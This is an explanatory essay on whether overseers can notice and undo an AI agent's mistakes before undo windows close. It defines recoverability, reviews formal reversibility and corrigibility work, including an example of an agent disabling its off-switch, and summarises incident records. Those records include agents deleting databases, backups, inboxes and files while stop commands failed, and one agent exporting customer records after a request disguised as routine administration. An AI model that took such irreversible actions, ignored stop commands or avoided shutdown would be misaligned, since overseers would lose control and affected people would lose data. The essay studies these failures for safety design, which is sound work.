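# Whether people can undo an AI agent's mistakes in time

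## What makes an undo path usable

AI agents are AI systems that act through tools, such as by editing files, sending messages or making payments. Designers commonly guard against agents' mistakes by providing a way to undo them, such as an undo button, a backup or a refund. Many people would call any action that can be undone this way reversible. A mistake is recoverable only if the person responsible for the agent can notice it, understand it and finish undoing it while that is still possible.

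Suppose an agent sends an email to the wrong client from Gmail. The account is set to show an Undo button for 30 seconds, the longest of the four periods listed in Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. The person who set the agent to work next looks at their phone six minutes later, when the button is gone. Gmail has no other way to recall a message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

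The **overseer** is the person responsible for noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes, whether an ordinary user or a trained operator. An **undo path** is any means of restoring the earlier state after an action, and the **undo window** is the time from when the action takes effect until that path closes. The **time to notice** runs from the action until the overseer becomes aware that something is wrong, and is infinite if that never happens. The **correction time** is the time to notice plus the time to understand the problem, decide what to do and complete the undo. The **time margin** is the undo window minus the correction time. In the example, the undo window is 30 seconds and the overseer doesn't see the phone for six minutes, so the time margin is below minus five and a half minutes.

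The word "recoverability" has another meaning in work on agents. In *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, Zhang and Liu (2026) apply it to saved progress, asking whether an interrupted agent has a suitable point from which to resume. That property of the software's records is separate from an overseer's chances of undoing a mistake in time.

### From the first sign to the finished undo

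Repairing a mistake takes several steps, which have to succeed in order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists four for shutting down a dangerous system: detect, understand, decide and intervene. It points out that if detection comes late, a mechanism that works may never be used. The same holds for a misdirected email, though it helps to divide the first and last steps further.

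To use an undo path, the overseer first needs a sign of the mistake on a channel they can perceive, such as a screen, speech, a phone notification or a letter. Some mistakes, called silent errors, produce no warning, failed check or other visible sign. Others produce a sign that soon disappears. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) surveys 19 documented response windows and places pop-up messages and banners in the range of one to ten seconds. The interface can also hide the agent's work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from public incident records in which a user asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Microsoft's design guidance, *Pattern 9C*, describes undo as two tasks, telling the user that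 the system changed something and providing a way to reverse it.

The overseer then has to notice the sign and work out which action caused it, whether that action was a mistake, whether it can be undone, and exactly what the undo will revert. Microsoft's list of common pitfalls includes users not knowing that they can correct the system, not knowing how, and not being able to tell which output their correction applies to. All of these delay the correction while the time left to undo the action runs out.

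People who understand a problem don't always act on it, either. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, recounts an accident at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man lay caught at the bottom of an escalator for more than twenty minutes while riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference, but they show how widely the time from visible danger to pressed button can vary with the same machine and button. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) counts intervention as meaningful only if the person has the authority, time, evidence and interface to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also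 includes skill and willingness. The first group of riders seem to have lacked willingness, or perhaps they just didn't think of the button.

Next, the command must reach the system and take effect. Wang and colleagues recount how a director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw begin to mass-delete her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands, but none halted it, and she had to get to her computer to terminate the process. Delivery takes time even when nothing fails. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), which times software agents rather than people, counts an action as done only when the application receives it. One of its experiments varies only the delivery delay, from 0 to 40 milliseconds, to test whether an identical order succeeds or fails. A person might be delayed by a phone without signal, a forgotten password or a support queue.

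Finally, the undo has to finish before the undo path closes, and the agent's own action can close it. A coding agent running in the editor Cursor deleted a company's production database and every volume-level backup in roughly nine seconds. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, wiped a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. In both cases, also from Wang and colleagues, the action removed the ordinary means of reversing it, so a faster response after the deletion was complete would have helped little.

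Because the steps follow one another, a strong step does not make up for a weak one. If each of five steps (sign, noticing, decision, delivery, completion) succeeds 90% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed about 59% of the time.

Wang and colleagues give some idea of where it breaks. They sorted 695 documented incidents into failure modes, four of which concern what happens after an error:

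| What went wrong after the error | Incidents (of 695) |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed it before it affected later steps or people | 152 |
| The failure was visible, but left no real chance to stop the action before it took effect | 60 |
| An attempted stop or handover did not restore human control | 42 |
| Those affected could not undo the action or obtain a remedy | 42 |

One incident can fall under several modes. The two repositories behind the corpus collect cases that caused harm or drew controversy, so most mistakes that someone quietly fixed will be missing. The counts show that every part of the chain fails in practice, but not how often.

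### Stopping, cancelling and undoing

**Stopping** interrupts an action that is under way. It prevents further effects but, as Perez observes, does not undo what the system has already done. By the time Meta's director had terminated the process on her computer, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The loss grows while the overseer reacts, so there is no single deadline for a stop. If an agent deletes two emails a second, an overseer who needs a minute to notice and halt it has 120 emails to restore. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems through a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

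A pause is a milder form of stopping because the system can resume afterwards. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who pauses automatic parking until a group of small children has passed, then lets the car continue.

**Cancelling** stops an action that is on **hold**, meaning that there is a delay between the agent's command and its effect. A timely cancellation leaves nothing to repair because the action hasn't yet affected the outside world. Gmail's "Undo Send" is a form of cancelling, despite its name. When Google (2009) introduced the feature, it explained that Undo Send "can't pull back an email that's already gone" and only held the message, at that time for five seconds. Strictly speaking, the email to the wrong client could only be cancelled, during the 30 seconds before it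 was sent.

Undoing applies to completed actions, and *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) says exact restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, that state can be written back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. People can easily mistake a lesser operation for undoing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives two examples: reverting a local file does not retract a release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data the agent has already copied.

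Once an email has been delivered, the only remedy is compensation, such as a second message asking the client to disregard the first. This may be good enough, but the client has still read the original. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, distinguishes compensatable actions from reversible ones, and its rollback dialog marks the effects that the software cannot compensate for automatically.

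A single mistake can require all of these operations. Suppose an agent is emailing the wrong attachment to a mailing list of 500 people. When the overseer steps in, 200 messages have arrived and 20 are on hold. Stopping the agent spares 280 recipients, and cancelling the held messages spares another 20. For the remaining 200, the overseer can only write an apology.

### A working definition

Let *W* be the undo window. Split the correction time into *N*, the time to notice; *D*, the time to understand and decide; and *A*, the time to act, counted until the undo is complete. The recoverability of an action for a given overseer is then

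**P(N + D + A ≤ W)**

where *N* is infinite for an error that the overseer never notices. An action is recoverable for that overseer if the probability is high enough. How high depends on what is at stake: nine in ten might do for a calendar entry and would be reckless for a house deposit. The formula also covers a hold, provided that the clock starts when the agent issues the command and *W* is the length of the hold.

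This is a working definition, not an established standard, but other fields have long used comparisons of the same form. Australia's building code, ABCB's *NCC 2019 Volume Two* (2019), requires designers who model a fire to show that occupants have more time to escape than they need. In computer security, Winn Schwartau's condition is that protection time must exceed detection time plus reaction time. In his example, a jewellery store's alarm and police response together take 121 seconds, so the robbers get away if the window glass holds for less than that.

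For AI, the closest precursor is *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which names four factors that affect whether an operator can intervene in time: time delay, observability, human attention and correctability. It rates them in different units, such as a scale from 0 to 5 for observability and hours of monitoring per day for attention. Expressing everything as time lets one subtract the result from the window.

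In *ASET And RSET*, Purser (2003) complains that calculations of escape time in a fire usually focus most on people's movement towards the exit, and often oversimplify or ignore other stages. Timing how fast a user can click Undo would repeat that error, because it measures part of *A* and leaves out *N*, which is nearly all of the delay in the email example.

Two consequences follow from the formula. The first concerns silent errors. If *q* is the probability that the overseer ever notices, then

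P(N + D + A ≤ W) = q × P(N + D + A ≤ W, given that the overseer notices)

and recoverability can never exceed *q*. An overseer who misses one error in five for good has a ceiling of 80%, even with a backup that lasts for ever. Longer windows help with slow noticing and do nothing for errors that stay hidden.

Average correction times can mislead. Suppose an overseer is at the screen half the time and corrects mistakes in 20 seconds, and is away the other half and needs an hour. The average is about 30 minutes, but a 35-minute window rescues only half of the mistakes, the same half as a 30-second window. This is why the definition uses a probability. *Required Safe Egress Time* (Averill, Reneke and Peacock, 2008) similarly recommends that building evacuation models take distributions as inputs and produce cumulative distributions as output.

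The formula simplifies in two ways. *W* is sometimes uncertain, since a recall that works only on unread mail stops working once the recipient opens the message, which could happen at any time. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that the stages may overlap and that intervention need not wait for a complete explanation. An overseer who trusts the undo can use it first and investigate afterwards, which shortens *D* considerably, but this works only if a mistaken undo does little harm. Measuring *N*, *D* and *A* for a real person is a separate problem.

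### Why the action alone does not settle it

Most classifications assign reversibility by type of action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, for example, lists sending communications as irreversible, and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) does the same for sending an email because the software cannot restore the earlier state by itself. These labels give information about *W* but not about *N*, *D* or *A*, which depend on who is overseeing the agent and in what circumstances.

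The table takes the same wrong email through four situations, with invented but plausible figures.

| Situation | Time to notice | Time to understand, decide and act | Time available | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the desk, confirmation in view | 5 s | 10 s | 30 s | +15 s |
| At the desk, confirmation behind another window | 50 s | 10 s | 30 s | −30 s |
| Away from the desk, phone in a pocket | 360 s | 10 s | 30 s | −340 s |
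| Phone in a pocket, ten-minute hold | 360 s | 10 s | 600 s | +230 s |

If another window covers the confirmation, someone who would otherwise have had plenty of time to undo the action can miss the chance, even with the same message and button. The way the confirmation is delivered can also exclude some people entirely. If a screen reader, which turns on-screen content into speech or braille, does not announce the confirmation, its user may get no sign of it during those 30 seconds.

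Whether an undo path is usable also depends on who is there to use it. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child who has no account and doesn't understand the system. An adult with the right app might stop the oven in seconds, but the child has no way to stop it, so *A* is infinite.

An agent running at three in the morning may make a mistake while its overseer is asleep, and the effect of an undo may change as time passes. Waghmare and Sufi tested ways of recovering a file after an agent had edited it. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text, but it also erased any changes someone else had made in the meantime. Restoring the copy before anyone else edited the file would have avoided that loss. A merge preserved both the original text and the other person's changes when the edits were in separate paragraphs,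 but left the conflict unresolved when they overlapped.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of oversight should measure detection, the quality of intervention, time, cognitive load and the outcome of recovery, not just check for an approval button. Such a test of the email agent's undo path would have to include the overseer's phone, its notification settings and the hours at which the agent works.

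## How reversibility has been defined for artificial agents

Researchers first defined reversibility for agents that learn in simulated worlds. In 2026, others proposed definitions for agents that use real tools. Most of these definitions depend on whether the agent, or the software around it, could restore an earlier state. None includes the time a person needs to notice that something is wrong.

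### Early definitions: what the agent can still reach

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers assign to outcomes. If they reward a robot for crossing a room quickly and forget about the vase in its path, the robot may well knock the vase over. Early work on reversibility tried to discourage such side effects without requiring designers to list everything the agent must leave alone.

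Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured how much of the world an action puts out of the agent's reach. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γⁿ]

where π is any plan the agent could follow, n is the number of steps the plan takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. R is 1 if the world is already in state y and 0 if the agent can never get there. Relative reachability compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, and averages the losses over all states s:

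penalty = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In a world with a single file, the file can be in its folder, in the recycle bin or erased. The agent can move it between any two of these states in one step, except that an erased file stays erased. With γ = 0.99, moving the file from its folder to the bin lowers the reachability of "in its folder" from 1 to 0.99 and doesn't lower the reachability of the other two states, so the penalty is about 0.003. Erasing the file instead lowers the reachability of both "in its folder" and "in the recycle bin" to zero, so the penalty is about 0.66.

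A simpler penalty, one minus the reachability of the baseline, reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In a test world where a box blocked the way, agents with this penalty pushed the box permanently into a corner. Agents with relative reachability took a longer route that left the box movable.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could go on to collect under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward then falls by

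λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Knocking over a tin of paint lowers one of them to 4 and happens to raise another to 12. The changes add up to 8 out of 30, and with λ at the paper's default of 0.67 the robot loses about 0.18 of reward. Randomly generated auxiliary functions worked surprisingly well, and in one small test world five of them sufficed.

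The formula counts gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids its own shutdown gains attainable reward, and Turner and colleagues wanted designers to remain able to correct it. The penalty also depends on whether the comparison lets the agent act after a delay. In one of their examples, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary function rewards staying on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step secures a total reward of 250. Doing nothing at that step leaves 249 attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next one, so the penalty is 1. If the comparison instead assumes that the agent keeps doing nothing, the difference is 250.

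Later work made the method less computationally demanding and easier to tune. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a single random reward function. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ during operation, which provides guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

Computing what an agent can reach is impractical in all but small worlds. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, therefore estimated reversibility from experience. They define the degree of reversibility of an action as

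φ(s, a; K) = the highest probability, over all plans, of returning to s within K steps after taking a

and approximate it from the order of events. In a record of a kitchen, a door appears open before closed about as often as closed before open, but an egg always appears whole before it appears broken. A classifier that has to tell which of two observations came first can only guess about the door and will be nearly certain about the egg. When its confidence passes a chosen threshold, the method treats the change as irreversible, and one version of the algorithm rejects the action and draws another. The classifier can mistake habit for impossibility, since closing a door looks irreversible if the agent never happens to reopen one. For this reason Grinsztajn and colleagues assume agents that keep learning and whose behaviour stays somewhat random.

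Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, dropped the classifier and added an explicit undo. Each action starts a countdown of K steps. The program records a 1 if the agent returns to the earlier state before the countdown ends and a 0 if it doesn't. The action's reversibility score is a running average of these results. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the program puts the agent back where it was. In CliffWalking, a standard test world with a path along a cliff edge, this cut falls by more than 99.8%. The countdown resembles an undo window, but the program evaluates every action immediately and can reset the simulation at will, and an overseer can do neither.

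### Classes for agents that use tools

The 2026 schemes classify actions by what it would take to reverse them, because nobody can restore the world to its earlier state after an agent has sent an email or made a payment.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, studied users who change their instructions while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, in their use of the word, leave the world unchanged, as when an agent reads a file. Reversible actions have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse but allow a remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, and irreversible actions allow neither. The reversibility ratio of a task is

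ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) ÷ all tools available for the task

If an event-planning agent has four tools for reading, two for creating and deleting drafts, one for sending email and one for paying a non-refundable deposit, its ratio ρ is 6/8, or 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least a share 1 − ρ of the agent's actions will carry unavoidable costs if the user's wishes change. This follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often and the new wishes conflict with the actions that can't be undone. An agent that only reads files incurs no such costs, whatever its ratio.

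When a revision arrives, their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it, undoes or compensates for the work from that point on, and replans the rest. In an experiment of 1,008 runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, this matched the quality of starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. The theory treats the moment of the revision as "exogenous and unpredictable" and leaves out wall-clock time, on the grounds that it plays no role in rollback decisions. But time matters a great deal for a ticket with free cancellation until midnight, because undoing the same booking costs more after the deadline.

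Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and suggest a policy for each. Their registry applies the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration is possible | Act, then notify | 31 |
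| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate the consequence | Never act autonomously | 115 |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration from the previous section, and few tools seem to meet them all. Sufi reviewed a sample of the registry, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were stricter. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry lists as restorable, and only one kept that label. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who can perform the recovery.

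A tool's record may also include an optional undo window, but the criteria for the five classes do not compare this window with anyone's response time. The policy for R1, "act, then notify", depends on somebody receiving the notification.

The experiments on later edits show indirectly why response time matters. Waghmare and Sufi tried restoring a saved copy, which erased colleagues' later edits, and merging the changes. They also tried a cautious rule that restores the copy only if nobody has edited the file since. This rule never destroyed a colleague's work, but it left the agent's mistake in place whenever a colleague had edited the file.

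Similar problems arose in other software. In Git, which records the history of a software project, the command meant to undo the agent's latest commit instead removed a contributor's later commit from the history and left the agent's in place. In a database, dropping a table that the agent had created restored the original state but also erased a row that someone had added in the meantime. The tests did not vary the delay, but a longer delay gives other people more time to make such changes. If colleagues edit a shared file at random, once every two hours on average, the chance that nobody has edited it is about 96% after five minutes and 2% after eight hours.

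Whether an action can be undone can depend on the browser. Reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns the world to its earlier state, while compensation produces a different state that somebody accepts instead. The difference between the earlier state and the new one may be trivial, as when Waghmare and Sufi created and dropped a certain kind of database table and found an empty internal table left behind. It may also be considerable, as when an agent cancels a hotel room by mistake and books another, perhaps at a higher price and further from the station.

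One can check whether restoration has succeeded by comparing the state before and after. Whether compensation has succeeded depends on who is judging. Waghmare and Sufi leave that judgment to the "principal", the actor whose authority and recovery tools are under assessment, while Zhai and colleagues require the result to be acceptable under the user's new instructions. Neither test requires the consent of affected outsiders, such as a client who received the wrong email. To address this, *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that designers describe an undo by its consequences as well as its command, and give affected outsiders a way to contest an action. For example, a customer should not need access to an employee's agent console to have a record corrected. It also recommends more evidence and independent review before actions that are harder to repair.

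Mistakes that can be compensated for also need to be noticed quickly. An apology for a wrong invoice costs little on the same day and considerably more after the client has paid. Whether an action belongs in a class such as R2, which requires a "bounded, knowable cost", can therefore depend on whether the overseer responds within an hour or a month later.

### The same deletion, watched and unwatched

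Suppose an agent moves the wrong folder to a recycle bin that empties after an hour. On Monday the overseer is watching and notices within a minute. On Tuesday the agent makes the same mistake while the overseer is asleep, and nobody looks for eight hours.

The overseer gets the folder back only on Monday, but the agent could restore it in one step on both days. On each day, the earlier state's reachability is 0.99 if γ is 0.99, the rewards the agent could attain are identical, and the agent's probability of returning to that state within K steps is 1. Zhai and colleagues would call the action reversible on both days, and it belongs in R1 both times if the three conditions hold.

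| Definition | Who restores | How time enters | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The agent, following its best plan | Discount per step | Absent |
| Attainable utility preservation | The agent, once designers have corrected its reward | Discount per step | Absent |
| Learned reversibility | The agent, following its best plan | Limit of K steps | Absent |
| Learned reversibility with rollback | The learning program | Limit of K steps | Effectively zero |
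| Reversibility ratio | The agent, after the user's revision | Only in the order of events | Outside the model |
| R0 to R4 | The principal | Optional undo window | Absent |

Zhang and Liu likewise begin their model of recovery with a detected event and leave the detection to a separate component.

The agent's ability to undo its own actions matters, because an overseer can tell it to restore a deleted folder. This makes the undo quicker, but the overseer still has to notice the mistake first. An agent that checks its own work may also repair some mistakes before anyone sees them, and for those its own ability is the right measure. But if the agent deleted the folder because it mistook it for the one it was supposed to delete, it will have no reason to restore it until somebody objects.

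### Replacing the agent with a delayed overseer

Relative reachability needs two changes to distinguish the Monday case from the Tuesday case. It must consider the states the overseer can restore instead of those the agent can reach, and it must account for the delay before the overseer starts. None of the works discussed here makes both changes for a person who must first notice the mistake, so the derivation below is new, not an established result.

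Let x be the state just after the agent's action and y the earlier state. The overseer begins to act after a delay L = N + D, the time to notice plus the time to understand and decide. Meanwhile the world moves on from x to another state, x(L), as bins empty, colleagues edit files and the agent perhaps continues working. Let h be what this particular person would do, given their skills, accounts and software. The overseer's version of reachability is then

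R_h(x; y) = E[probability that h restores y, starting from x(L)]

where the probability is 0 if L is infinite. In place of the best possible plan there is now a real person's behaviour. Grinsztajn and colleagues already allow a similar substitution, since they also define reversibility for an agent that follows a fixed way of acting.

In the simplest case, the undo path works perfectly until it closes at time W, and nothing else changes. An overseer who starts at time L succeeds if the time to act, A, is no longer than W − L. Averaging over the possible delays gives

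R_h(x; y) = P(N + D + A ≤ W)

This is the working definition of recoverability from the previous section. The more general version also covers mistakes that gradually become harder to undo, such as an error in a shared file that colleagues keep editing.

To turn this into a penalty that distinguishes one lost file from a hundred, one can add up the losses over every item i that the overseer might want back, with a weight wᵢ for its importance:

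penalty = Σᵢ wᵢ × max(R_h(baseline; i) − R_h(current; i), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them. If restoring the folder takes two minutes, its R_h is 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, so the penalty is zero on Monday and the folder's full weight on Tuesday. An agent that assigns a 70% chance to the overseer being awake would set R_h to 0.7. If the bin emptied after 24 hours, R_h would be 1 on both days.

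The new penalty could create a bad incentive, because an agent could lower it by waking the overseer every time it deleted a draft. Penalties have created bad incentives before. In one experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, a penalty for irreversible changes from the world's starting state led agents to take a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. The agent's reward would therefore need to include a penalty for interrupting people.

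### Whether existing definitions already allow this

The older definitions are general enough to let a designer include a sleeping overseer in the simulated world. This alone changes little, because R still takes the maximum over the agent's own plans, and the agent can restore the folder while the overseer sleeps.

The "inaction rollouts" in the final version of relative reachability come much closer. Krakovna and colleagues introduced them to capture delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks only when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. They let the world run for k steps while the agent does nothing, measure reachability from there, and average the results with weights (1 − γ)γᵏ. The weights add up to 1, so they can be read as a probability distribution over delays. If γ is 0.99 and a step lasts a minute, the average delay is 99 minutes, and the chance of a delay shorter than the bin's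 one hour is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. The folder's reachability therefore drops from 1 to about 0.45, so the measure does penalise a bin that empties soon.

But the result is 0.45 on both Monday and Tuesday. The designer sets the delay by choosing a discount factor, γ, which is the same for every overseer. To obtain R_h, one would replace the weights from γ with the probabilities of this overseer's delays, and replace the agent's best plan with what the overseer would actually do. The objection is largely correct about the mathematics, which needs little more than different inputs, but those inputs are facts about a person and can't be obtained by choosing a different γ.

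The change of restorer has a precedent too. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticised earlier measures for counting only the agent's own future abilities. When their agent finishes, it receives an additional reward of

γ × α × Σ P(V) × V(final state)

where each V measures how well others could do from the state the agent leaves behind, P(V) is the probability that V is the right measure, and α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much the agent takes them into account. In one of their examples, an agent that holds on to a tool it no longer needs prevents others from finishing their work. A variant of the reward considers only whoever would be worst off, which could protect an overseer with fewer means of recovery than everyone else.

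Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also note that the others need not start from exactly the state in which the agent stopped, so their method can allow for eight hours passing before the overseer wakes up. Their paper does not model how anyone discovers a mistake, so a user of the method would still have to specify how long that takes.

### The assumption of a vigilant overseer

Some formal work includes a human who can intervene, but assumes that this person responds reliably. Nayebi (2025, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*) studies corrigible agents, meaning agents that accept correction and shutdown. In the basic game, the agent can propose an action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The agent's priorities, in order, are deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting impact and doing its task. The impact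 term is a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot observe the whole state of the world.

Nayebi proves that such an agent will defer, even to an imperfect human. Proving that the human is better off on average requires further assumptions, including that the human is vigilant. A vigilant human always switches the agent off when the proposed action has a lower expected value than switching off, given what the human has observed. If an action has an expected value of −10 and switching off is worth 0, a vigilant human loses nothing, but a human who approves one in ten such actions without reading them loses an average of 1 per action.

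A human who approves a proposal that looks beneficial but contains a silent error still satisfies the vigilance assumption, and the theorem guarantees only that such approvals do no net harm on average. The game also does not measure how long the human takes to reply. Because the agent waits for approval, a slow reply delays the work instead of using up an undo window. Some real systems that hold or pause actions work similarly.

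An extended version of the game has several rounds and a meter that tracks how much control the human has lost. Nayebi mentions that one could reduce the value of a shutdown as the meter rises, so that a late shutdown counts for less. But the meter rises with the riskiness of the agent's moves, and an overseer sleeping for eight hours does not affect it.

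## Incident records: when people noticed and what they could still undo

Incident reports sometimes include details that the formal definitions leave out, such as an overseer being away at lunch. A detailed report can show when the overseer noticed the mistake, what they tried and whether they could still undo it. Large collections of reports mostly lack those details, but they show how many ways a correction can fail.

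### The study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues drew their incidents from the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, two public collections that rely mainly on press reports and together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which gave 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They read the linked reports and discarded 135 records that did not concern an agent, 52 in which nothing had gone wrong, and 68 in which the problem did not arise between the agent and the people dealing with it.

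Wang and colleagues screened a random 280 of the records the search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents in the two repositories, so the 695 are roughly three-quarters of the total.

Two of the researchers described what broke down in 200 of the incidents, grouped the descriptions into failure modes and revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. In one revision they separated cases where nobody had time to step in from cases where somebody stepped in but it didn't work. Two coders later classified 139 incidents independently. Their agreement on the modes ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

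They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person was involved each time the system contributed, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, and people delegated the task, approved proposals or watched.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 | 88 |
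| During interaction | Unclear provenance of information | 184 | 40 | 224 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | 81 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation | 170 | 91 | 261 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | 42 |
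| When wrong | No effective repair | 22 | 20 | 42 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 | 56 |
| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | 16 | 28 | 44 |
| Over time | Emotional and cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 | 54 |

On average, an incident has 1.6 modes.

The sharpest contrast is in "no timely intervention", which applies to about 1% of the low-autonomy incidents and 22% of the high-autonomy ones. This is to be expected, since an agent can act on its own error within seconds, while a chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. Undetected failures are less common in the high-autonomy incidents (16%, compared with 25%), perhaps only because a deleted database is harder to overlook than an invented footnote. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences. Their corpus covers a decade, with most of the high-autonomy incidents in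 the later years, and journalists' interests changed over that time, which could explain some of the differences.

### Errors that outsiders found

A failure that goes undetected at first can enter an incident repository only if someone notices it later. In several of the study's examples, that person was not the overseer. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after the report was published. In Portland, an Alexa speaker recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. The couple found out only when the employee told them.

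An outsider who spots a mistake usually can't undo it. The academic, for example, could object to the report but not withdraw it. The time to notice therefore includes the time the outsider takes to find the error, decide it is worth mentioning, and reach someone who can correct it. If a client receives the wrong invoice on Monday, opens it on Wednesday and writes back on Friday, the sender's time to notice is four days, even if the sender was watching the screen closely.

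Some errors can no longer be fully undone by the time anyone finds them. An agent from the software company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and let everyone else in. Developers published more than 170 applications with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. Correcting the code is easy, but it does not retrieve records that strangers may have copied.

### Errors that left no time to act

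In another of the study's cases, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by phrasing the request as routine administration. The firm required no approval before the export, and the log recorded it only after the data had left. Even someone reading the log continuously would have learned of the export too late to stop it.

Even when an action takes longer, people are slow compared with software. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an unverified account from September 2026 in which a developer told the coding agent Claude Code to change only a copy of some files. A Windows directory link led it to the originals, and it deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. At that rate, an overseer who stopped the agent after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files. When an agent works this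 fast, the overseer has to depend on a hold before the deletion or a backup to restore from afterwards.

### Stops and repairs that did not work

In some of the study's cases, people failed to stop the AI for reasons that had little to do with speed. Users of the companion chatbot Replika told it to stop making sexual advances, but it continued or became more insistent. At a telecommunications firm in Australia, a bot sent technicians out by mistake and kept sending them while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot would not recover the cost of technicians already on the road.

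When people did regain control, they generally used something other than the interface they used to instruct the agent. A German man's Alexa began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out, and he could not turn it off from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who went into the flat and unplugged it. The time an overseer has to act can therefore depend on who is near the machine.

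Repairs can also fail after appearing to succeed. Microsoft's Copilot falsely said that a German journalist had committed crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the false statements, but they returned three days later, so a check on the first day would have counted the correction as a success.

In another case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. The overseer had noticed and understood the mistake, but there was no way to undo it. The member had no connection with the agent or its user, and may never have learned why they lost their place.

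### Five timelines

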